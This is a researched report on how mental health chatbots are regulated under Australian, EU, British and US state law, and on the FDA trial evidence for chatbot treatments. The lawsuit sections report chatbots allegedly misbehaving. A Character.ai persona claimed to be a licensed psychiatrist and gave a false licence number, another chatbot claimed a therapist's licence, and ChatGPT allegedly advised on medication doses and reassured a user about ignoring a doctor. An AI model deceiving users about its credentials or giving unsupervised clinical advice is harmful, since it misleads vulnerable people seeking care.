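In 2021, however, the Australian government removed 15 kinds of software from device regulation. Item 14E of the Department of Health's *Therapeutic Goods (Excluded Goods) Amendment (Software-based Products) Determination 2021* excludes digital mental health tools, including CBT tools, that are based on established clinical guidelines. The exclusions for wellness coaching and self-management do not apply to software for diagnosing a disease or making decisions about its treatment, but item 14E has no such limit. A company can therefore say that its software treats an anxiety disorder and still avoid device regulation,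 if the software meets the item's conditions.

The TGA's *Excluded software* (2024) explains those conditions:

- The software must deal only with mental health. An app that uses CBT to manage diabetes symptoms does not qualify.
- It must follow a guideline that health professionals widely accept in Australia. A single research paper is unlikely to be enough, and neither is a guideline that the maker wrote.
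- The app must name the guideline and let users open it easily. A link in the user manual does not count.
- The treatment must not be a novel one that is still in trials.

The TGA's example of a qualifying product is a website that offers CBT sessions for anxiety. The sessions follow guidelines from the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists, and the site links to those guidelines.

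It is debatable whether a generative chatbot could qualify. Its maker could instruct the model to follow the college's anxiety guideline, link to the guideline on the screen and point out that CBT is not a novel treatment. The link would meet the literal display requirement, which is only that the user can read the guideline. It would be harder to show that the software is "based on" the guideline. In a worked example, the TGA denies the exclusion to a tool that diagnoses depression and suggests treatment because the tool does not show that its algorithm is based on a clinical guideline. The chatbot's maker could cite its prompt and perhaps its training as evidence, but neither guarantees that a given reply will follow the guideline. The maker of a scripted chatbot would have a much stronger case if clinicians had written every reply from the guideline.

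The TGA excludes a product with several functions only if all of them meet the exclusion criteria, which would be a further problem for a companion such as Robin. Robin's affectionate small talk follows no clinical guideline and would be difficult to separate from any CBT in the same conversation.

In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a TGA presentation, Harradine (2026) reports that the agency has identified only a few tools that meet all the criteria for the exclusion, although stakeholders still believe it covers every digital mental health tool. The government created the exclusion to avoid duplicating the national digital mental health standards it expected to introduce. But those standards are voluntary and apply to services rather than products, so they do not replace device regulation.

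The exclusion may not remain in its current form. In the consultation for the TGA's review of AI regulation, 62 per cent of respondents said it was no longer appropriate, according to Harradine. The agency then gathered views through its *Digital Mental Health Tools User Survey* (2025) and set up a group of 20 experts. As of July 2026, it had yet to develop options for changing or removing the exclusion and put them to public consultation. It still listed the exclusion on its website around the end of October.

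The TGA is also planning a review of health chatbots. If a chatbot has medical functions, the agency wants the supplier to remove them or enter the product in the national register before continuing to supply it. A similar review of AI scribes, which write up consultations for clinicians, has already led to compliance action. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that the agency found "scope creep" in some of these products after a year of talks with vendors. Chatbots carry the same risk, because a developer can add therapy by editing a prompt. Tracey Duffy, a senior TGA official, said the agency intended to refine the existing rules rather than introduce new ones.

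### Robin in three systems

The table applies these rules to three of the descriptions from Robin's app store page. As before, only the description changes.

| Store description | European Union | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relax and manage everyday stress" | Not a device | Not a device, unless marketing or use points to clinical symptoms | Not regulated, as wellness software |
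| "Encourages sleep and breathing habits which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Unclear; if a device, probably class IIa or higher | Probably a device, class I | Unclear; depends on whether the anxiety is "serious" |
| "Treats depression" | A device, probably class IIa or higher | A device, probably class I | A device that must be on the national register |

The FDA accepts the anxiety description's wording for a wellness product, but the same wording would be riskier elsewhere. It would be riskier in Britain because it does not limit Robin to people whose anxiety is below the clinical level. Australia's self-management exclusion resembles the FDA's policy, since it covers healthy choices that reduce the impact of an existing condition. But the TGA applies it only to conditions that are curable, cause no long-term disability and are safe for an ordinary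 person to manage without a professional. Everyday nerves would probably qualify, but many anxiety disorders would not.

Claiming to treat depression makes Robin a medical device in all three jurisdictions, but the level of scrutiny varies. Britain might let the maker certify Robin without outside approval, while the EU would probably require a notified body to assess it. In Australia, Harradine lists software that provides therapy directly to a person among high-risk uses. According to rapath's *Software & AI*, an unofficial summary of the Australian rules, the risk class rises with the harm that a wrong output could cause, up to class III if it could lead to death.

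Britain and Australia also differ over apps that score questionnaires. In Britain, an app can add up a user's PHQ-9 answers and report "moderate depression" without becoming a medical device, provided that typical users can check the result without a calculator. The TGA's questionnaire exclusion covers an app that only passes the answers to a health professional, but not one that tells the user how severe their depression is. The same TGA document also excludes software that reproduces paper mental health assessments in electronic form, so it is arguable whether an app that reports severity is excluded in Australia. If Robin's model asked the questions in conversation and interpreted the answers, Robin would lose the British exception and might move into class IIa for giving a tentative diagnosis.

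If the company called Robin "a friend who listens" and made no health claims, Robin would probably fall outside the device rules in all three systems. The MHRA would have the most room to disagree, because it can consider how people use the product. The EU AI Act's ban on certain manipulative techniques could still apply, because it does not depend on a medical purpose.

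## When does a chatbot's conversation count as therapy under US state law?

US states regulate therapy as an occupation. They license people to practise it and forbid anyone else to do the work or use the titles. FDA regulation depends on a product's intended use, while state licensing depends on who is treating whom. So even if Robin is not a medical device, a state could object that its maker is offering therapy without a licence.

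Licensing laws typically restrict both who may do the work and who may use the title. In California, for instance, nobody may practise psychology or claim to be a psychologist without a licence, according to the summary of existing law in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026). The restriction on titles is fairly easy to apply to software, but the restriction on the work is harder to apply because legislators wrote it for people. A chatbot cannot hold a licence, and it is unclear whether the chatbot or the company running it would be practising. Since 2025, several states have passed laws that restrict offering or advertising therapy through AI.

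### What Illinois forbids

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Under section 20, no person or company may provide, advertise or otherwise offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

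The act defines therapy as "services provided to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". The federal definition of a device also covers diagnosis and treatment, but "improve" covers more, because a service can improve the mental health of someone who has no disorder.

A second definition, of "therapeutic communication", does not directly restrict a company that sells an AI companion to the public. The term includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy in response to psychological or emotional distress", which describes most of what a companion does. But it covers only conversations in a clinical or professional setting, and the legislature used it only in the rules for licensed professionals.

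Licensed professionals may still use AI for scheduling, billing and routine messages. They may also use it to write up therapy notes, track progress in anonymised data and find outside services for a client. They remain fully responsible for the results. Before using AI to help with a session they record or transcribe, they must tell the client in writing that they will use it and for what purpose, and the client must agree. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement.

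A professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that the professional has not approved. AI also may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even under supervision. In this respect, the act restricts supervised use more than unsupervised use. A psychologist in Chicago could not give patients a chatbot that comforts them between sessions, even if the psychologist read the transcripts every morning, but the same patients could confide in ChatGPT on their own.

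The definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, presumably to exempt them from the limits on AI. Read literally, it would also bar psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

The act also has no exception for software that the FDA has authorised. Rejoyn, for example, is software that treats depression partly through lessons based on CBT. On a literal reading, offering it in Illinois is offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts. Its maker could argue that a prescribed product is not a "service", or that federal device law overrides the state's ban. Both arguments seem reasonable, but a company that had paid for a trial would probably not want to depend on them.

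### Would Illinois cover a companion that never mentions therapy?

The act exempts peer support, religious counselling and some self-help material. The first two exemptions offer chatbots little protection. Peer support must come from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from addiction, and a language model has no such experience. Religious counselling must come from clergy or other religious leaders acting within their religious duties, so an app that imitates a priest would not qualify.

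The third exemption, which matters more, covers publicly available self-help and educational material that does not "purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". The legislature was presumably thinking of things like workbooks and websites. It is debatable whether a chatbot is "material" at all, because it answers one person about one problem, while a workbook contains the same text for every reader.

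If a chatbot counts as self-help material, whether the law restricts it depends almost entirely on the maker's claims. Robin could take users through CBT every night as long as neither the company nor Robin called it therapy. If a chatbot does not count as self-help material, the word "improve" in the law would mean that many wellness chatbots need a licensed professional to run each conversation. The law would then restrict most of the wellness market rather than a handful of "AI therapists."

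Courts seem more likely to adopt the narrower reading. The phrase "provided to" suggests that the purpose of the service matters, and courts tend to read laws that carry penalties narrowly. Under the broader reading, a court would also have to explain why a chatbot that promises calm is therapy but a yoga class that promises calm is not. But the legislature named "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" in the act's statement of purpose, so a court could not treat the act's application to chatbots as accidental.

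Robin is therefore probably outside the act if the company describes it as "a friend who listens", and clearly inside if the company says it "treats depression". "Relax and manage everyday stress" is harder to classify. It was among the safest descriptions under the FDA's policy, but it comes closer to a promise to "improve" mental health than "a friend who listens" does, so the company would be safer in Illinois if it said less about health.

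### Three kinds of AI therapy law

Other states have copied Illinois or chosen a different approach. The dates and penalties below come from the Illinois act and *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey for the app company Veisund.

| State | Main rule | In force | Penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, including through AI | 1 August 2025 | Up to $10,000 |
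| Rhode Island | Almost the same as Illinois | 22 June 2026 | No dollar amount |
| Nevada | No claims that AI provides professional mental health care, and no AI specifically programmed to provide it | 1 July 2025 | Up to $15,000 |
| Tennessee | No claims that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 | $5,000 |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal but must meet disclosure and data rules | 7 May 2025 | Up to $2,500 |

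Vermont passed its own version of the licensed-only rule in June 2026, according to Moen.

Nevada's AB 406 applies to companies that supply AI as well as to clinicians and schools. It bars these companies from representing that a system can provide professional mental health care, or that the system or any "component, feature, avatar or embodiment" of it is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. The word "avatar" matters for services such as Character.ai, where the company may describe its product as entertainment while a character claims to be a psychiatrist.

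Nevada also bans any system "specifically programmed" to provide something that would count as professional mental health care "if provided by a natural person". This rule applies whatever the maker claims. Suppose Robin's store page mentioned only friendship but its system prompt read "take depressed users through a course of CBT". Nevada could treat that prompt as the violation. Robin's actual prompt mentions no disorder, so it probably complies with this rule. ChatGPT probably does too, because OpenAI programmed it for general use.

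To apply the rule, Nevada has to ask whether a person doing what the chatbot does would need a licence. A friend who says "that sounds horrible" clearly wouldn't, and someone who diagnoses depression and plans its treatment clearly would. The answer is harder for a coach who suggests a bedtime and a small task for tomorrow. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers interprets the ban as covering apps that offer diagnoses or treatment plans and any system sold as a substitute for licensed providers. That interpretation is sensible, although its second part is again about marketing.

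Tennessee's law is a single sentence. As Moen quotes it, nobody may advertise or present AI as being, or as "able to act as", a qualified mental health professional. A company that made no such claim could sell the same conversation that Nevada forbids. But Tennessee is the only one of the five states in the table where Moen found that a user can sue, through the remedies in the state's consumer protection act. Illinois, Nevada and Utah give users no such right in these laws, so the effect of their rules depends on whether the responsible agency is willing to enforce them.

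Utah assumes that people will use mental health chatbots. It lets a company call its chatbot a mental health product without a licence, but a company that does so takes on duties. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, again after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell or share users' health information or what they type, and may not use their messages to target advertising. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence if the state later brings a case.

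### Why the published counts differ

Moen counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Vermont, Tennessee and Utah. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026), a guide for therapists, also lists six, but includes Colorado and Maine instead of Rhode Island and Vermont. Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (November 2026) lists all of these states except Utah.

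The lists differ partly because they count different things. Ruder counted bans, which excludes Utah. "Ban" is a loose description of Tennessee's law, which restricts only what companies claim. Moen counted any law aimed at mental health chatbots, including Utah's, but left out laws that were not readable on an official site, which may explain why Colorado and Maine are missing. The Professions Cloud was writing for clinicians who want to know what they may do with AI. Together, the three lists cover eight states.

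These counts exclude companion laws, which set duties such as crisis referral for companion chatbots regardless of what their makers claim. Twelve states have such laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined the list. Senate Bill 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 on 30 August 2026 and the Senate 40 to 0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

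The June version of the California bill, which legislators later amended, was narrower than the Illinois act in two ways. First, it defined psychotherapy as services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Illinois definition also covers services to "improve" mental health, so a stress app would have been at much less legal risk under the California bill. Second, the bill exempted AI tools that the FDA had cleared, authorised or approved, as long as people used them for the authorised purpose. A company could therefore have offered an FDA-authorised tool in California that Illinois appears to forbid outright.

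Otherwise, the bill resembled the Illinois act. It would have barred anyone from advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or letting the chatbot claim to be a therapist. It would also have barred clinicians from letting AI make treatment decisions or assess how urgently someone needed care.

This last part seems to have caused the objections. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad and cited the need for a professional to directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited legislators to keep working on protecting professional judgment. His objection therefore concerned how clinics use AI at least as much as chatbots that call themselves therapists. The trade group TechNet had similarly complained that the bill would put a "clinician bottleneck" before care, as So reported in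 *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026). The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association also opposed it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, had supported it only if it was amended, according to the board's *Bill Analysis* (2026).

Even without the vetoed bill, California law already forbids AI products from implying, in their advertising or the way they work, that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. Newsom also signed AB 1979 on the day of the veto or shortly before. According to Nonalgorithmic, that law bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians and brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law.

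### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist called Emilie

A state does not need an AI therapy law to act against a chatbot that claims to be a doctor. Pennsylvania, which appears on none of the three lists, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, on 1 May 2026. It brought the case through its State Board of Medicine under the Medical Practice Act, an ordinary licensing law (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine*, 2026).

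The complaint centres on a character named Emilie, described on the site as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." According to the state's account, reported by Michigan Public (2026), an investigator told Emilie about feeling sad and empty, and Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it allegedly replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also allegedly claimed a degree from Imperial College London and a licence to practise in Pennsylvania, and gave a false licence number.

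The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* presents much of this as what the state's investigation "found". These findings come from one party to the lawsuit, not a judge. The state asked the Commonwealth Court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the conduct while the case continues.

If the transcripts are accurate, the state's argument about titles looks strong, since the character claimed a licence it could not have. It is harder to decide who is responsible for that statement. Users can create characters on the site, so the company could argue that it only hosts their fiction. The state would presumably answer that the company's own model produced the licence number. A court might also have to decide whether an ordinary user would take Emilie for a real psychiatrist. A warning that characters are fictional would help the company on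 this point, but it would carry less weight if Emilie gave a licence number when asked directly.

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* reported in October 2026 on a private lawsuit in which David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, accuses OpenAI of breaking California law. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped choose medications, gave dosing instructions and offered reassurance about the decision to ignore a doctor. He says he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. These too are allegations, and the timing of his hospital stay does not show that ChatGPT caused it.

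Pennsylvania's case is mainly about chatbot characters falsely claiming to be licensed, which a company can fix by stopping the claims. Rosenthal's allegations, as CBS describes them, are about the advice itself. If a court held that software practises medicine without a licence when it chooses a drug and dose for a particular person, OpenAI could not solve the problem with a disclaimer. It would have to change how ChatGPT responds when people ask for such advice. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that takes someone through treatment for depression, even in states with no AI therapy law.

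Under the Illinois act, by contrast, the department can investigate any suspected violation but must hold a hearing before it imposes a penalty. It sets the amount according to the degree of harm and the circumstances, and the company then has 60 days to pay. A $10,000 penalty is trivial for a large AI company, but the total could be much larger if the department counts one violation per user or per conversation instead of one per product, and the act does not specify which it should use.

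### Is talk therapy speech?

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and therapy consists largely of speech. States have usually defended their rules on therapists by describing therapy as professional conduct that happens to involve words. The Supreme Court weakened that defence in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026.

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who practises only talk therapy. Some of her clients under 18 wanted to change their sexual orientation or gender identity, and she was willing to help them try. A 2019 state law prohibited licensed professionals from doing this with minors (Fox, 2026, *What Social Workers Need to Know About the Supreme Court’s Decision*). Chiles argued that Colorado was restricting what she could say because it disagreed with one point of view.

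The Court agreed with her by eight votes to one. It held that a law regulating talk therapy based on the counsellor's viewpoint must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Under this test, which few laws pass, the government must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests. Docket Alarm's *Supreme Court Revives First Amendment Challenge to Colorado Conversion-Therapy Ban* describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the lower courts had not applied the required level of scrutiny. That is probably more accurate than commentators' frequent description of the Colorado law as struck down.

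Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. A SCOTUSblog commentary warns that the decision, if courts follow it, could endanger countless rules on what professionals tell their clients. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other laws that regulate medical practice. The technology industry group NetChoice takes the broadest view, arguing in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that the implications reach well beyond counselling and that governments cannot escape the First Amendment by relabelling speech as conduct.

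These commentaries are about professional speech in general, so applying them to AI therapy laws takes further steps. Colorado allowed counsellors to express one view and punished them for expressing the other. Illinois forbids AI therapy whatever the chatbot says, so its act does not discriminate by viewpoint in the way that troubled the Court. An unsigned case summary, caselaw-logger's *Chiles v. Salazar*, suggests that Justice Elena Kagan's concurring opinion leaves room for viewpoint-neutral health rules. Illinois could also argue that its act regulates who may offer a service, not what a licensed person may say. It is also unresolved whether a language model's output is anyone's speech. A company might claim the output as its own speech, or argue that users have a right to hear it.

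The three kinds of law are not equally open to a free-speech challenge. Courts have long let states ban false or misleading commercial claims, so Tennessee's law and the first part of Nevada's look fairly safe while the claim is false. If a chatbot did well in good trials, however, the claim that it is "capable of providing" mental health care might become true, and Nevada would be punishing a true statement. Utah's requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI is also easier to defend, since it compels only a short factual notice and doesn't restrict the rest of the conversation. The Illinois ban and Nevada's rule on programming are the most open to challenge because they restrict the conversation itself. A challenger could cite *Chiles* to argue that talk remains speech even when it is treatment, but *Chiles* does not decide the case.

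### Accountability, deception and access

Supporters' first argument for the laws is accountability. A licensed therapist must meet training requirements, keep records confidential and answer to a board that can revoke their licence. Someone who gets bad advice from Robin has no such board to complain to. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the California bill, says in his office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". Joy Alafia, who heads the state's association of marriage and family therapists, adds that a chatbot may simply validate a client when therapy would call for a different response.

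The other main argument is deception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a lawsuit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense use of Character.ai. The complaint alleges that a chatbot falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission that the committee quotes, the American Psychological Association argued that rules against people falsely using titles such as "psychologist" should also apply to chatbots. It is difficult to think of a good argument against that, since nobody loses useful care when a program is barred from inventing a licence number.

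Bans on the service itself remove an option for people who already struggle to get care. Padilla's office acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. The committee reports that nearly half of US adults with mental health needs face barriers such as cost, stigma or scarcity. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could deny its residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. That assumes the treatment is safe and effective, which a trial would have to show. But the objection is stronger against Illinois, whose act has no exemption even for a company that ran such a trial and won FDA authorisation.

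A ban is also unlikely to send people to therapists. Someone in Illinois who cannot find or afford one can still open a general-purpose chatbot. The companies most likely to leave the state are those that describe their products as mental health care, and some of these employ clinicians and write emergency procedures. As many people could then confide in software as before, with fewer of them using software designed for that purpose.

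Uncertainty about scope makes this worse, because cautious companies will leave markets where the law may still allow them to operate. Wysa's maker sells it as a wellness chatbot, but Padilla's office lists it among companies that advertise or offer "AI Therapists", and the committee's analysis describes it as designed to provide clinical CBT. If the people who wrote and analysed the California bill regarded Wysa as therapy, its maker can't be confident that an Illinois regulator would accept the wellness label.

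## What evidence does a chatbot need before it may be offered as treatment?

A company that wants to be sure it may call its chatbot a treatment can ask the FDA to authorise the chatbot. As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot for mental health care, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). Two companies advertise that their chatbots have an FDA designation that allows faster review, but the designation does not guarantee authorisation.

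### The review routes

The FDA has three routes to the US market, based on a product's risk. The 510(k) route is for low- to moderate-risk products that are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for products of similar risk that have no such equivalent. High-risk products need premarket approval, which requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness without relying on an earlier product.

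A chatbot meant to replace a therapist seems more likely to go through De Novo than 510(k). Its maker would probably prefer 510(k), since the FDA has already authorised software that delivers CBT. But that software supplements a patient's usual care under a prescriber's supervision, and none of it generates its own replies, so the chatbot would differ in both purpose and technology.

The trial matters more than the regulatory route. Many people in behavioural studies improve on a placebo, so the FDA typically looks for a randomised trial with a sham or active control. Ideally, the control group gets an app that looks the same, takes as much time and is equally engaging, but lacks the therapeutic part.

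### What one authorised product had to prove

Motivista, from Click Therapeutics, is a prescription smartphone programme for the "negative" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation and social withdrawal. It is not a chatbot, and patients use it alongside antipsychotic medication. The FDA cleared it through its 510(k) process on 30 July 2026, according to Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026), and Click announced the decision in October.

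Click's trial randomised 457 people with schizophrenia to Motivista or a control app that taught lessons about the illness, according to Psychiatric News' *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia* (2026). Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that after 16 weeks, symptom scores had improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the control app. The effect size (the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores) was 0.36, which falls between the conventional benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect and 0.5 for a medium one.

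The control group therefore achieved more than 60 per cent of the Motivista group's improvement without the therapeutic content. If Click had tested Motivista without a control group, it could have reported the full gain of 6.8 points rather than the 2.6 points attributed to the treatment. Everyone in the trial took a stable dose of antipsychotics and owned a smartphone, so the result may not hold for someone with a new diagnosis or no settled home.

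Authorisation does not mean a product works well. The consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that a computer game the agency had authorised for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder did little, if anything, for most symptoms.

### The advisory committee's prescription chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence a therapy chatbot would need. The agency described a hypothetical product and made it riskier in stages. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that panel members seemed shocked by the questions and at times lost for words.

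The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a starting case in which a doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a large language model to a patient with major depression, for use alone at home. The patient has become tearful under growing stress and has always refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The product is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

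Members thought such a chatbot could reach people sooner, especially in rural areas, and could help identify patients who need more care. They worried most about missed signs of danger, false or unsafe advice, and overuse. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the evidence they wanted before sale:

- a comparison more demanding than a waiting list
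- as few exclusions as possible, so that participants resemble real patients
- measures of daily functioning as well as the PHQ-9 depression score
- the rate at which the chatbot misses safety problems
- testing in steps, starting with clinicians overseeing the chatbot

The fourth item is easy to overlook because an average can hide it. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot, 50 of them mention suicide, and the chatbot misses five of those mentions. Those five people would barely change the average depression score, but the chatbot would have failed a tenth of the users for whom a failure could be fatal.

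The committee also wanted a clinician to rule out other causes, such as substance use or a metabolic illness, before prescribing. The maker would have to track the product's performance after it went on sale, because a model update can change how a chatbot behaves.

### Removing the clinician, and lowering the age

The FDA then asked about selling three over-the-counter versions of the product, each more independent than the last, and about giving the product to people aged 21 or under. The table combines the two FDA summaries.

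| Change to the product | Evidence the committee wanted | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed with depression | Results equivalent to supervised use, long-term safety data and a reliable check of the diagnosis; mild depression only | Symptoms could worsen without supervision, and people without the diagnosis could use it |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proven ways to rule out other illnesses, and extensive randomised trials | Members did not think AI could reliably rule out other conditions, judge severity and detect suicide risk |
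| The same, for several conditions involving sadness | A very high bar, including several layers of assessment, validated biological or behavioural markers and long-term research | More conditions mean more chances to miss one, and underserved patients might get a bot while others get a person |
| Use by people aged 21 or under | Large controlled trials run by specialists, with a design suited to each age group | Developing brains, uneven maturity, the role of parents and the harms of heavy screen use |

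A larger treatment trial would not show that a chatbot can also diagnose depression. In a typical treatment trial, researchers establish who has depression before anyone opens the app, so the results show only how the chatbot performs after someone else has made the diagnosis. They don't show what it would do for a user who feels sad because of bipolar disorder or a thyroid problem. That requires a separate study comparing the chatbot's diagnoses with those of clinicians who examine the same people.

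Members were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter version for young people. But their advice covered only medical devices, and the chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools. According to the GAO, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can treat people is a randomised trial of Therabot, published in March 2025 by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College, who built the chatbot. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that the team's early models, trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then trained Therabot on CBT-based conversations that experts had written for it. Building it took more than 100,000 hours of human work,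 according to the research-appraisal site The Mental Elf.

The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* describes a trial of 210 adults recruited across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to talk to it, and for the next four weeks they could keep using it without prompts.

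Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms fell more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list in all three groups. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users reported trusting Therabot and communicating with it about as well as they would with a mental health professional. Companies like to quote a 51 per cent fall in depression symptoms, as in the headline of Nearby's *AI Therapist Reduced Depression Symptoms by 51%* (2026). That fall is measured against users' own earlier scores, so it includes whatever recovery would have happened without Therabot.

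Staff also read every message in near real time, software flagged messages that suggested a crisis, and clinicians stepped in when they judged it necessary. The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with a clinical team. This was sensible for a first trial and matches the committee's advice to begin with oversight, but it doesn't show how Therabot would do unsupervised. Paying people to read every message would be expensive for a company with a million users.

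Eight weeks is also a short time to study depression, which often returns. The people who built Therabot also tested it. At the committee's meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. That seems a little harsh, given that Therabot had a randomised trial of 210 people. But it is fair to say that Therabot has not yet met the standard the committee set for the prescription chatbot, mainly because the trial compared it with a waiting list.

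### How a waiting list inflates the result

People tend to join a depression trial when they feel especially bad, so many will improve with or without treatment. An app also gives them daily attention and a reason to expect to feel better. People on a waiting list get neither, and some may put off seeking other help because they know their turn is coming.

Suppose participants start with an average PHQ-9 score of 16. The invented figures below show how many points each influence takes off the score in each of three groups.

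| | Chatbot | Control app | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery over time | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention and hope | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Therapeutic content | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Putting off other help | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total improvement | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The chatbot's benefit appears to be four points when it is compared with the waiting list, but it is only one point when compared with the control app. If scores typically vary by six points, the effect size is 0.67 against the waiting list and 0.17 against the control app, although the chatbot and its users are the same.

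The waiting-list result has some value if the alternative is doing nothing, because a user may not care whether the therapy or the attention helped. But the people likely to buy a therapy chatbot could also get attention and hope from talking to ChatGPT, and the waiting-list trial cannot show whether the therapy adds anything to that.

The choice of control also has a large effect on cost, which gives a small company a reason to choose the waiting list. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 70 participants to detect the four-point difference and about 1,100 to detect the one-point difference, because a difference a quarter of the size needs sixteen times as many people.

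### Other chatbot trials

Pooled results suggest that chatbots delivering CBT help somewhat with depression and hardly at all with anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression symptoms* (2026) combines ten trials on depression, with 1,301 participants, and finds an effect size of 0.40. Those results varied between trials by more than chance would explain. Across eight trials on anxiety, with 1,161 participants, the effect size was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

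The depression figure is slightly larger than Motivista's 0.36, but this doesn't show that the chatbots work better, because an effect size depends on the comparison. Motivista was compared with a control app that had its own lessons and similar levels of use. An older trial of the chatbot Woebot used a weaker control, in which college students received only information. After two weeks, the effect on depression was about 0.44, and anxiety did not differ between the groups, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025).

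A few recent trials have used tougher comparisons, but they are small. *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline* (2025) describes a trial in Hong Kong that randomised 124 people to a chatbot or a nurse hotline. Depression scores in the chatbot group fell from 5.1 to 3.7, but a score of 5 is on the border of mild depression, so most participants had little to treat. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the study but only 41 in the nurse group did, which makes it hard to trust a comparison between them.

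In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to assessment alone. The comparison between the two chatbots is the most relevant one for someone deciding which app to use, but with roughly 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a medium or large difference. Two competent chatbots are unlikely to differ by that much, so a maker would need a far larger trial to show that its product beats ChatGPT.

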